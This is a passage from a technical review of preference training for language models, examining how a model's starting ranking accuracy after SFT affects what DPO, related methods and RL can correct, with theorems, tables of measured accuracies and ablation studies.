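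### A guarantee that rests on initial accuracy

In one well-known setting, a model can train on its own labels and provably reach the right answer because it started out accurate. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, consider points from two symmetric clusters centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ labels new points, takes a gradient step as though those labels were correct, and rescales $w$ to length 1.

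If the initial error is below a constant $C_{\mathrm{err}}$, the classifier comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible error after seeing on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled points, where $d$ is the number of features. The central inequality is

$$\langle \mu, -\nabla L(w)\rangle \ge k\,\sin^2\theta$$

where $L$ is the average loss on the self-assigned labels, $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\mu$, and $k$ is a positive constant. Correctly labelled points turn $w$ toward $\mu$ and wrongly labelled ones may turn it away, but below $C_{\mathrm{err}}$ the correct ones outweigh the rest. The angle never grows beyond its initial value, so the error stays below the constant and the inequality applies again at the next step. Premises 2, 3 and 4 all hold here, with self-produced labels.

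Self-labelled training can improve the classifier here because the data form two clusters, from which the right direction can be found even without labels. In the linear example, the points formed a single round cloud that looks the same from every direction, so self-labelled training left the ranking unchanged. Frei and colleagues point out that, for Gaussian clusters, purely unsupervised methods can find the boundary just as well, but not which label each side gets. The initial accuracy determines which label each side gets and keeps the classifier close enough for the gradient to work.

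They also prove a two-stage result that resembles a warm start. If the clusters are far enough apart, supervised training brings the error below $C_{\mathrm{err}}$ with a number of labelled examples that does not depend on $\varepsilon$, and self-training then achieves the remaining reduction.

However, the required accuracy is much higher than "better than chance". For Gaussian clusters, the formula for $C_{\mathrm{err}}$ gives at most 0.16%, so the "weak" learner must already be right more than 99.8% of the time. The true threshold may well be much lower, but the theorem does not cover a model that orders 55% of pairs correctly. It would apply to preference pairs only if the feature differences between better and worse answers formed clusters of this kind.

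The table lists what each result requires of the starting model and whether a developer could check it.

| Theorem | Assumption on the start | Could it be checked on a real language model? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with exact gradients (Shi and colleagues) | Training starts at the reference model, with any ranking | Yes, but uniform sampling and exact gradients are out of reach |
| On-policy DPO (Kim, Yun and colleagues) | Enough coverage of the target for the batch size | Only roughly, because the target model is unknown |
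| Reward accuracy of DPO (Wills and colleagues) | Positive probability for each compared answer | Yes |
| Reward-weighted training (Wang and colleagues) | Positive probability for each answer; to rule out the long delay, the best answer already leads | The lead can be checked only where the best answer is known |
| Convergence of repeated IPO (Chen, He and colleagues) | Positive probability for each answer | Yes, but win rates can be measured only for a short list of answers |
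| Majority voting (*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*) | The initial majority answer stays the majority | The initial majority can be checked in advance, its persistence only during training |
| Self-rewarding (Fu and colleagues) | Confidence of at least $c$ on every prompt, at the start and in all later rounds | Initial confidence can be estimated on sampled prompts; later confidence only during training |
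| Lock-in of one output (Wei and colleagues) | One output has nearly all the probability and users already favour its features | The output's share can be estimated by sampling; users' preferences are harder to measure |
| Self-training on two clusters (Frei and colleagues) | Initial error below $C_{\mathrm{err}}$ | Error can be measured on labelled pairs, but the constant depends on a cluster structure that may not exist |

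## Measurements of whether preference training corrects wrongly ranked pairs

Premise 1 of the informal argument, that a model's ranking after SFT correlates positively with the target ordering, is an empirical claim, and so is the idea that preference training then corrects the pairs still in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues tested both on open models in 2024, and several later methods are direct responses to their findings.

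### Rankings before preference training

They computed the ranking accuracy of fourteen models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, on 1,000 examples from each dataset. Some models had only been pretrained, and others had also gone through SFT or preference training. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the fourteen.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Chance |
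|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test split | Crowdworkers | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% | 50% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test split | Reddit votes | 23.1–24.8% | 40.6–45.3% | 50% |
| Alpaca Farm | Several human raters per pair | 39.1–42.1% | 49.8–55.6% | 50% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | Synthetic pairs | 65.9–79.6% | 56.6–95.1% | 50% |
| UltraFeedback, full order of four answers | GPT-4 | 1.2–1.8% | 2.1–3.5% | 4.2% |

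Every model gave the rejected answer a higher raw probability than the preferred one in most of the human-labelled pairs. Tau is about −0.08 on HH-RLHF and −0.52 on the Reddit data. Length accounts for much of this, because people usually prefer the longer answer and longer answers have lower probabilities. After length normalisation, tau is between −0.01 and 0.11 on HH-RLHF and Alpaca Farm, and still negative on the Reddit data. So on these three datasets, premise 1 is false for the raw probabilities, which models sample from, and at best weakly true after length normalisation.

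SFT does not seem to teach models to rank preferred answers higher. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred answers, and ranking accuracy did not rise significantly. They find this unsurprising because such training contains no information about which of two answers is better. Results for the released models are consistent with this. Zephyr 7B SFT, built from Mistral 7B, has a length-normalised accuracy of 54.5% on Alpaca Farm, against 53.2% for Mistral, and 49.5% on HH-RLHF, against 52.9%.

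### Rankings after DPO

Preference-tuned models did little better. Their accuracy stayed below 60% on every dataset except Synthetic Instruct GPT-J, though two of them just reached 60% on the training split of the Reddit data. For Tulu 2 and Zephyr, the tables also give accuracy before DPO. DPO raised or lowered their accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points across the six datasets. With 1,000 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

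Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with SFT and then DPO, using three random seeds for each model. They trained the two smaller models for five passes through the data and Llama for one. During training, they tracked 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly and whether the current model did.

At the point of lowest validation loss, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong pairs had changed to the right order. This figure comes from one Pythia run, and the other runs show the same pattern. The loss had fallen mostly because DPO widened the margin on pairs that were already correct. Ranking accuracy rose substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. If the reference model ranks 46% of pairs correctly, correcting fewer than a tenth of the other 54% adds less than 5.4 points, before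 subtracting the pairs that DPO turns from right to wrong.

Nine runs on three models are decent evidence for HH-RLHF, but the runs used no other training dataset. Only one rater labelled each pair in HH-RLHF, so most people may have agreed with the model on some of the pairs counted as wrongly ranked.

Pairs that start in the right order can also lose margin when later labels reward a different quality, and overall accuracy may barely change. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) follows individual pairs through two successive rounds of DPO. When training for harmlessness followed training for helpfulness, only 39.3% of held-out helpfulness pairs gained margin. The losses were concentrated among the pairs that the model had ranked most confidently.

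### Why the loss can fall while the order stays wrong

The explanation lies in the reference term of the DPO loss. For one pair, let $h$ be the chosen answer's log-probability under the trained model minus the rejected answer's. Let $c$ be the reference model's error, measured the other way round: the rejected answer's log-probability minus the chosen one's. It is positive when the reference ranks the pair wrongly, and at the start of training $h = -c$. The loss on the pair is then

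$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h + c)\big)$$

The trained model ranks the pair correctly exactly when $h$ is at least zero. Since the loss falls as $h$ rises, this is the same as

$$\ell \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The table shows what this requires when $\beta = 0.1$. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and a weight of 0.5 (omitting the common factor $\beta$).

| Reference error $c$ | Loss at which the order becomes correct | Weight of the pair at that point |
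|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair with $c = 1$ switches to the correct order almost at once. A pair with $c = 50$ switches only when its loss falls to a hundredth of the starting value, and it stops having much influence on the update long before then. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly have a negative $c$, so any loss below 0.69 keeps them correct. Because the starting order determines how far each pair's loss must fall, the pairs ranked correctly after training were mostly those that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

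More training would not always help. The closed-form optimum multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer, so it corrects an error only if

$$c < \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With 80% of raters in agreement and $\beta = 0.1$, the largest error that training can correct is $c = 13.9$. Correcting an error of that size requires a loss of $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$. To correct a larger one, the implicit rewards would have to imply more agreement than the raters showed. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 raises the limit to 139 but weakens the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

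Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO, which trains the model to improve on the reference log-ratio by a fixed amount, $1/(2\tau)$. Here $\tau$ is a regularisation setting, not Kendall's tau. If the reference log-ratio favours the wrong response by more than $1/(2\tau)$, the pair is still wrongly ranked even when the loss is zero. With $\tau = 0.1$, the limit is 5.

Errors in real data can be far larger than any of these limits. Chen and colleagues list three of the hardest HH-RLHF pairs for Pythia, with $c$ of 458, 423 and 419. In the first, a user has said they will check whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The chosen answer is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." Nearly any long paragraph is less probable than a two-word reply, so this error is very weak evidence of whether the model can tell good advice from bad. It would also be undesirable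 for the model to give that exact paragraph a higher probability than "You're welcome." Part of the low correction rate is therefore an artefact of comparing raw probabilities of answers with very different lengths.

Length does not fully explain these results, because DPO moved all three pairs away from the labelled order. Their average losses after training were 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95, all above the starting value of 0.69.

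A small example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows how that can happen when answers share parameters. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore lowers that of the second, which is the best. Suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of the first answer with the third, and five of each of the other two pairs. DPO then raises the first answer to 47% and lowers the best one to 21%, which gives an average reward of 0.895, compared with 1 for an even split. With the same true rewards but ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raises the best answer to 48% and the average reward to 1.17.

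### The gap between actual and ideal accuracy

The formula for the optimum also lets Chen and colleagues estimate how accurately a perfectly trained model would rank the pairs. They used Alpaca Farm because it records individual votes, and tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. For Zephyr 7B after DPO, the ideal accuracy by raw probability was 90% to 100%, with a median of 99%, but the model's actual accuracy was 42%. Across four tuned models and both ways of scoring, actual accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal accuracy.

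These ideal figures are probably too high. When all four raters agreed, the calculation sets $\alpha$ to about 0.999, which is a lot of confidence to draw from four votes. Even with $\alpha$ this high, the optimum at $\beta = 10$ would correct errors only up to $c = 0.69$. The raw log-probabilities of two ordinary answers usually differ by much more than that, so the ideal accuracy at this setting should be close to the starting model's, about 42%. A minimum of 90% is hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta = 0.01$, where unanimous raters correct errors up to about 690, an ideal near 100% is plausible. The gap is therefore real for the small values of $\beta$ that most developers use, but its size at larger values is doubtful.

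### Changing the weight of misranked pairs

DPO can reduce its weight on a pair before the model ranks the pair correctly, a problem that *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls "premature satisfaction". Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference ranks a pair wrongly, with $c = 3$. Once training has closed two thirds of the gap, the pair is still in the wrong order, but its weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. The paper's method, HyPO, keeps the weight higher by treating the reference as neutral on every pair that the reference ranks wrongly, which gives this pair a weight of 0.73. On pairs that the reference ranks correctly, HyPO is identical to DPO.

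Starting from the same Llama 3 8B SFT model, training on UltraFeedback gave a ranking accuracy of 60.4% with HyPO and 55.9% with DPO (tau of 0.21 and 0.12). This is fairly direct evidence that the reference term holds back corrections, but removing that obstacle still leaves about 40% of pairs in the wrong order. A better reference does not solve the problem either, since a model already trained with SimPO, a method that uses no reference, ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs wrongly.

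HyPO also improved win rates by an average of 8.9 points in the Llama 3 tests. Only about half of that gain came from the change in weighting, and the rest came from using a SimPO-trained reference and requiring an extra margin on every pair. Yuan and colleagues warn that when the label is wrong and the reference model is right, their method pushes the model harder toward the mistake.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also singles out pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Only for those pairs, the loss adds a penalty on the answer that the reference model would give by always choosing the most likely next token. Training therefore pushes the model away from this answer, which is nearly the opposite of using the starting model's preferences as a guide.

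In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) seem to recommend the opposite of HyPO. They reduce the weight of misranked pairs, on the grounds that DPO rarely corrects them, and concentrate on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Their method raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat answers, from 48.2% to 54.7% with Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 20.6% to 22.5% with a Mistral model. A variant that gave misranked pairs more weight did worse than plain DPO.

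FocalPO uses implicit rewards to decide whether a pair is "ranked correctly", and these are zero for every answer before training. At the first step it therefore cannot distinguish pairs that the SFT model ranks correctly from pairs that the SFT model ranks wrongly. It favours pairs on which DPO has already made progress, whatever their starting order, so its result does not necessarily support building on a head start. HyPO and FocalPO can both help because they sort the pairs by different criteria.

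The FocalPO comparison is also uneven, because its two versions change the DPO weights by very different amounts. The successful version changes them only mildly, so a pair whose labelled order has a 10% probability under the implicit rewards keeps 79% of its DPO weight. The unsuccessful version uses an exponent twenty times as large, and it may have failed more because of the size of the change than its direction.

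### Rank correlations before and after training

Studies of DPO usually compare two answers per prompt. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use five, which lets them measure how well a model orders a longer list. Five language-model set-ups each wrote one answer to every prompt, and a separate reward model ranked the answers. Haldar, Xing and Song kept only prompts where answers next to each other in the ranking had clearly different reward scores, which left 1,675 for training and 369 for testing. They used length-normalised log-probability as a model's score for each answer.

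The models were pretrained but had no separate SFT stage. Haldar and colleagues trained them with DPO on pairs, and with their own method, f-RPO, which uses the whole ranking at once. The table gives Spearman correlations with the target ordering, averaged over five seeds for the trained models.

| Model | Before training | After DPO | After f-RPO (reverse-KL version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
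| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The 1.5B model started slightly below zero and gained the most. With 369 prompts, a random ordering would give an average within about 0.05 of zero 95% of the time, so the model's initial ranking is better described as uncorrelated than reversed. The results still count against the informal argument, because two models that started with almost no correlation learned a positive ranking from external labels, while the 7B model, which started well ahead, improved least. The 7B model did keep its lead through training, and it had that lead without an SFT stage.

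Haldar and colleagues also prove a condition for the trained model to reproduce a whole ranking. For each pair of neighbouring answers that the reference model has in the wrong order, they divide the gap in learned scores by the reference error. The ranking is certain to be correct if $\beta$ is no larger than the smallest of these ratios, so a single pair can set the limit for the entire dataset.

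The correlations may reflect answer quality less than they seem to. One of the five answers came from Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, by far the weakest generator, whose answer ranked last on 80% of prompts before filtering. A model that always put this generator's answer last and ordered the others at random would get about 66% of pairs right, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.33. The untrained 7B model has a tau of 0.36. It may well judge answers in a subtler way, but recognising the weakest generator's answers would be nearly enough for that score.

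### Misranked pairs in classifiers, before and after a warm-up

A warm-up that reduces misranking can make a large difference to pairwise training, depending on the loss. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared the final AUC, the equivalent of ranking accuracy for their classifiers, with and without cross-entropy training before the pairwise stage. The averages below cover eight text tasks with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct.

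| Pairwise loss | Weight on badly misordered pairs | AUC without warm-up | AUC with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | The same as for mildly misordered ones | 71.8% | 84.0% |
| Logistic | Levels off as the error grows | 80.4% | 84.5% |
| Squared hinge | Grows with the error | 86.6% | 86.7% |

The share of misranked training pairs explains why a cross-entropy warm-up helped the hinge loss more than the squared hinge. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, that share stayed high for many updates when training used the hinge loss alone. A cross-entropy warm-up lowered it before the pairwise stage began, which left fewer pairs for the hinge loss to correct. The squared hinge lowered it quickly without a warm-up, so adding one had little benefit.

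Pretraining can provide some of the benefit of a warm-up. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared image classifiers with random and pretrained starting weights, and found that a warm-up produced smaller and less variable gains with the pretrained ones. But the Qwen model in the table is also pretrained, and it still gained 12 points from a warm-up with the hinge loss, so pretraining does not replace a warm-up for every loss.

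With the logistic loss, which DPO uses, the warm-up improved results by about four points. However, cross-entropy alone averaged 86.2%, and on seven of the eight tasks it scored higher than cross-entropy followed by the logistic pairwise loss. The warm-up therefore mainly limited the damage from a poorly suited loss.

### Ranking accuracy and generated text

All these accuracies and correlations describe answers written by someone else. To relate them to a model's own answers, Chen and colleagues sampled 500 answers from Pythia 2.8B at different points in DPO training and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still improving at that point, so ordinary overfitting does not explain why the two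 diverged.

They then multiplied the reference term in the loss by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. A smaller $\gamma$ makes wrongly ranked pairs easier to correct, because the loss needed to correct them becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when $\gamma$ was at least 1.25, but with smaller values, ranking accuracy could rise while the win rate fell.

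Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Likelihood displacement is a plausible mechanism. Near the reference model, small changes in the probabilities of the labelled answers come with similar changes in the probabilities of the answers the model is likely to write. Further from the reference model, DPO can keep widening the margin while probability moves to text outside the labelled pairs, a shift that ranking accuracy does not measure.

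In experiments by Haldar and colleagues, better rankings did not always come with better text. A version of DPO for whole rankings raised the Spearman correlation of Qwen2.5 1.5B from −0.04 to 0.05, but when asked which breed of dog is smallest, the trained model repeated the question and then produced the same meaningless token until it reached the length limit. The same method improved the ranking of Llama 3.1 8B, but a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained one only 48.6% of the time. Haldar and colleagues' own method did better on both measures, so rankings and text can improve together.

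Even for a single choice from a short list, probabilities and samples can disagree. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) tracks which brands models recommend at each stage of training. In OLMo 3 7B, DPO appeared to raise the rate of one kind of pick from 37% to 51% when measured by log-probabilities, but only from 34% to 36% in sampled answers. The two methods agreed to within a few points for the other two model families in the comparison, but the log-probabilities alone would not have revealed the discrepancy in OLMo.

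The starting model can also change how DPO affects generated text, which measurements on fixed pairs would not detect. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) measures the distance between sampled answers and answers written by people, using numerical representations of the texts. DPO moved the samples further from human writing in all four settings when it followed SFT on human answers, but closer in three of the four when it started from the original checkpoint. One likely reason is that SFT had already brought the model close to human writing, so DPO had more room to increase the distance than to reduce it.

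## Training runs with and without a supervised stage

Since 2023, several groups have directly tested what SFT contributes by omitting it, shortening it or deliberately degrading it, then running the second stage as usual. For that stage, some used DPO or a close relative, usually on answers that other models had written in advance. Others used reinforcement learning (RL) with an automatic check of each answer. In RL, the model being trained writes the answers itself, so the starting model determines which answers can be rewarded. Findings from RL therefore only partly apply to DPO.

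### Zephyr and the chat template

The best-known ablation is in *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which turned the pretrained Mistral 7B into a chat model. *ZEPHYR* used about 200,000 dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5, for SFT and UltraFeedback pairs for DPO. The table compares four ways of training, with one pass through the data (an epoch) in each stage. GPT-4 was the judge for both MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval, which in this version measures the win rate against an older OpenAI model.

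| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

In this table, SFT made a much larger difference than DPO. DPO alone did far worse than SFT alone, and adding DPO after SFT raised scores by only 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval, where the standard error is about 1.2.

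One MT-Bench question is what position you are in after overtaking the second person in a race. In the transcripts, the DPO-only model gave the right answer, in the same words as the model trained with both stages, but then kept printing the markers that open the system, user and assistant turns. Tunstall and colleagues concluded that it had trouble learning the chat template, the fixed layout that separates one turn from the next.

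The DPO gradient suggests that DPO teaches the model less about where to stop than SFT does. The chosen and rejected answers share a template and an end marker, so much of the gradient from these shared parts cancels. SFT has no rejected answers, so every example teaches the model where to stop. DPO's peak learning rate was also one-fortieth of SFT's, so DPO was less able to teach the model anything new.

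The strongest model was trained with one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO, and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval. Its accuracy on the training pairs was already perfect after the first DPO epoch, but the extra epochs still helped. When SFT had run for more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

### A task with no format to learn

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, March 2026) reports a newer test that uses no template. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. An added output layer scores each of the two labels, so the model doesn't write any text. Each preference pair consists of the correct label and the wrong one. Since every prompt has exactly one pair, accuracy on this task is the same as ranking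 accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy at the best epoch |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The output layer presumably starts with random weights, so the DPO-only run began with a ranking no better than chance. The run in the last row began its DPO stage with 89.87% of pairs in the right order. The two runs finished 0.6 points apart. Even this gap may overstate the benefit of starting DPO after supervised training, because Feng and Yang tuned the DPO settings on the nine-epoch SFT model and then used them for every run. They ran each configuration once and treat the differences as descriptive.

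They explain the good result of DPO alone by the similarity between the preference signal and the supervised one. For two labels the similarity is in fact almost an identity. Let $m$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one. The correct label then has probability $\sigma(m)$, and the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

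The second formula uses the loss that Feng and Yang print, which has no reference model. With $\beta = 0.2$, "DPO only" is ordinary supervised training with the score difference divided by five. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that chat models don't need SFT. It is better evidence about ranking, because external labels brought a model with no initial ranking advantage to nearly the same result as a model with a very large one.

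Feng and Yang also had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets. DPO after SFT raised the score for overlap with the real poems by 0.19 and 0.28 points in two set-ups but did not raise it in a third. The score's standard deviation across random seeds was about 0.28, so these gains are hard to distinguish from noise.

### How much SFT is enough

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of SFT in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on seven fractions of UltraChat, from 1% (about 2,000 dialogues) to 100% (about 208,000). They then ran DPO and seven related methods on UltraFeedback, starting from each of these models and from the pretrained one. With 5 to 10% of the SFT data, most methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with all of it. The score was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a harder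 version of the test that Tunstall and colleagues used.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) arrived at nearly the same amount using a different method. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, they stopped SFT early at several points and ran DPO from each. Most of the benefit to the later DPO model came within about the first 150 steps. At their batch size of 128, that is 19,200 examples, or roughly 9% of UltraChat. They also tracked a quantity computed from the model's scores for the first token of its answer, which levelled off at about the same time. They interpret this as SFT moving the implicit reward into a reasonable range, but it could equally reflect the time a model needs to learn how an answer begins.

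The comparison with no SFT at all is harder to interpret. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that even a small fraction of SFT data did much better than none. But they tuned the learning rates on models that had already gone through SFT, and tried none above one millionth. In a separate experiment, pretrained starts did best at rates six to ten times as high. The models without SFT may therefore have done worse partly because their learning rates were too low.

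That separate experiment concerned ORPO, which is meant to make the SFT stage unnecessary. ORPO adds the SFT loss to a preference loss and trains the pretrained model on both at once. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback data used in every stage.

| Starting model | Loss in the preference stage | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Preference and SFT | 14.8% |
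| SFT | Preference and SFT | 13.4% |
| SFT | Preference only | 24.1% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues compare the first row with the last and conclude that a separate SFT stage improves ORPO, but those rows differ in both the starting model and whether the second stage includes the SFT loss. When only the starting model changes, the win rate falls slightly. The gain appears when the SFT loss is removed from the second stage. A natural reading is that imitation and comparison interfere with each other when they share a stage, and that separating them lets a developer have both. An SFT start may be necessary for the gain, but the table has no run that tests this by training the pretrained model with the preference loss alone.

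### Gentler SFT and the later DPO result

Wang, Cheng and colleagues also changed the SFT learning rate and kept the DPO settings the same. The win rates are again from AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00002 | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.000005 | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00002 | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.000001 | 6.7% | 21.5% |

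Differences of a point or less after SFT grew to two to six points after DPO. Wang, Cheng and colleagues explain this by deriving SFT from a broader objective, in which the model should match the expert's behaviour while staying close to the pretrained model in KL divergence. Different measures of "matching" lead to different losses. With the measure that leads to ordinary SFT, the pretrained model appears in the objective only as a constant, $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which has no gradient. Nothing in the loss therefore keeps the model near its starting point, and a smaller learning rate is a rough substitute for that constraint.

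Other measures keep the restraint. Let $u$ be the logarithm of an example answer's probability divided by its probability under the pretrained model. If we leave out a term that estimates the value of the prompt, the version based on Pearson's $\chi^2$ maximises

$$u - \frac{u^2}{4}$$

This peaks at $u = 2$, so training stops raising the answer's probability once it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as high as before. Ordinary SFT maximises $u$ itself, so it has no such stopping point. On Mistral, the $\chi^2$ version scored lower than ordinary SFT before DPO (6.2% against 6.7%) and higher afterwards (23.1% against 21.5%). Llama showed the same reversal, but the final difference was only 0.7 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.8 points for win rates of this size, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

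The learning-rate result is larger, but differences in training code could explain part of the gap. Wang, Cheng and colleagues trained the models with the lower learning rate themselves, but for the usual rate they evaluated models that another group had trained and released. The lower rate also did not always help, since with SimPO in place of DPO it reduced Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, from 22.6% to 14.9%.

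All of this work follows much the same recipe. Tunstall and colleagues, who published theirs in full, ran one epoch of SFT on UltraChat at a learning rate of 0.00002, then three epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback at 0.0000005 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Both later groups used the same two datasets in the same order, so their results are not fully independent. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) still describes the SFT stage as "typically imperative to convergence". The recipe's popularity is good evidence that it works and is convenient, but does not show why it works.

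### Starting scores and final scores

If a head start directs later training, a better SFT model should lead to a better final model. The largest study of this question used RL rather than DPO. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours. After SFT they applied GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem, scores them, and raises the probability of those above the group's average.

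The table compares two ways of predicting the score after RL from the SFT model, using each one's Spearman correlation with that score. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, so it measures how many problems the model can solve at all, which is close to coverage.

| What varied during SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
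|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Models with higher SFT scores usually had better final performance, with fairly high correlations of about 0.7, although the paper emphasises cases where a high SFT score was misleading. Pass@64 predicted final performance better than the SFT score did.

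To see why, suppose one model solves half of all problems every time and the other half never. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 50%. A second model solves each problem one time in ten, so its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@64 is $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%. RL can improve the second model on every problem, because a group of samples will often contain a correct answer to reward. On the problems the first model never solves, every sample gets the same reward, so RL has no signal to learn from.

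Training for eight epochs on the same SFT data gave a better SFT score than training for two, but a visibly worse result after RL. Similarly, training on the shortest worked solutions raised the SFT score quickly, but RL then added less. Kang and colleagues also found that the model's loss on held-out SFT examples is a useful warning sign. With too many epochs, this loss rises even as the SFT score improves. Its correlation with the final score was 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Mistral.

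Qwen3 4B, trained from its base version, was an exception. SFT raised its score substantially, but models with different amounts of SFT finished RL at about the same level, and repeating the data for more epochs lowered the final result.

### Wrong examples that help

Another RL study found almost no relation between the SFT score and the final score. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They put errors into the worked solutions, such as a wrong operation or a made-up number, and carried each error through the rest of the solution. They made 361 versions of the SFT data by varying the type, position and share of errors. After SFT on each version, they ran GRPO on the original problems, judging outputs against the correct answers. They counted a problem as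 solved if either of two attempts was right.

SFT alone reached 43.6% accuracy with clean solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. After GRPO, both groups were at about 60%, and the worst of the 361 versions finished 1.8 points below the clean one. The correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO ranged from −0.06 to 0.00, depending on how many attempts the test allowed.

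The correlation is near zero partly because the final scores hardly differ, which leaves little to predict. The more striking finding is that GRPO brought even the worst SFT model, which solved close to 0% of the problems, to within two points of the clean start. The most damaging corruption kept the correct reasoning and replaced only the final answer. A model trained that way may still reason properly and then write down the wrong number, a habit that RL can easily correct. Its SFT score would then greatly understate what it can do. This would also reconcile the study with that of Kang and colleagues, whose SFT variants differed in how many problems the model could solve at all.

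Misra and colleagues then reduced SFT to almost nothing. They wrote three-line examples that had the right layout but a wrong sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26.

| SFT before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight examples with correct sums | 60.9% |
| Eight examples with false sums | 69.3% |

Eight false sums could teach the model where to put its reasoning and its answer, but they can't have taught it arithmetic or a preference for right answers over wrong ones. The grader accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker, so a correct solution in the wrong layout counts as a failure. The model without SFT also looks much less deficient with more attempts. With 32, it solved 80.1% of problems, and no kind of SFT added more than 10 points.

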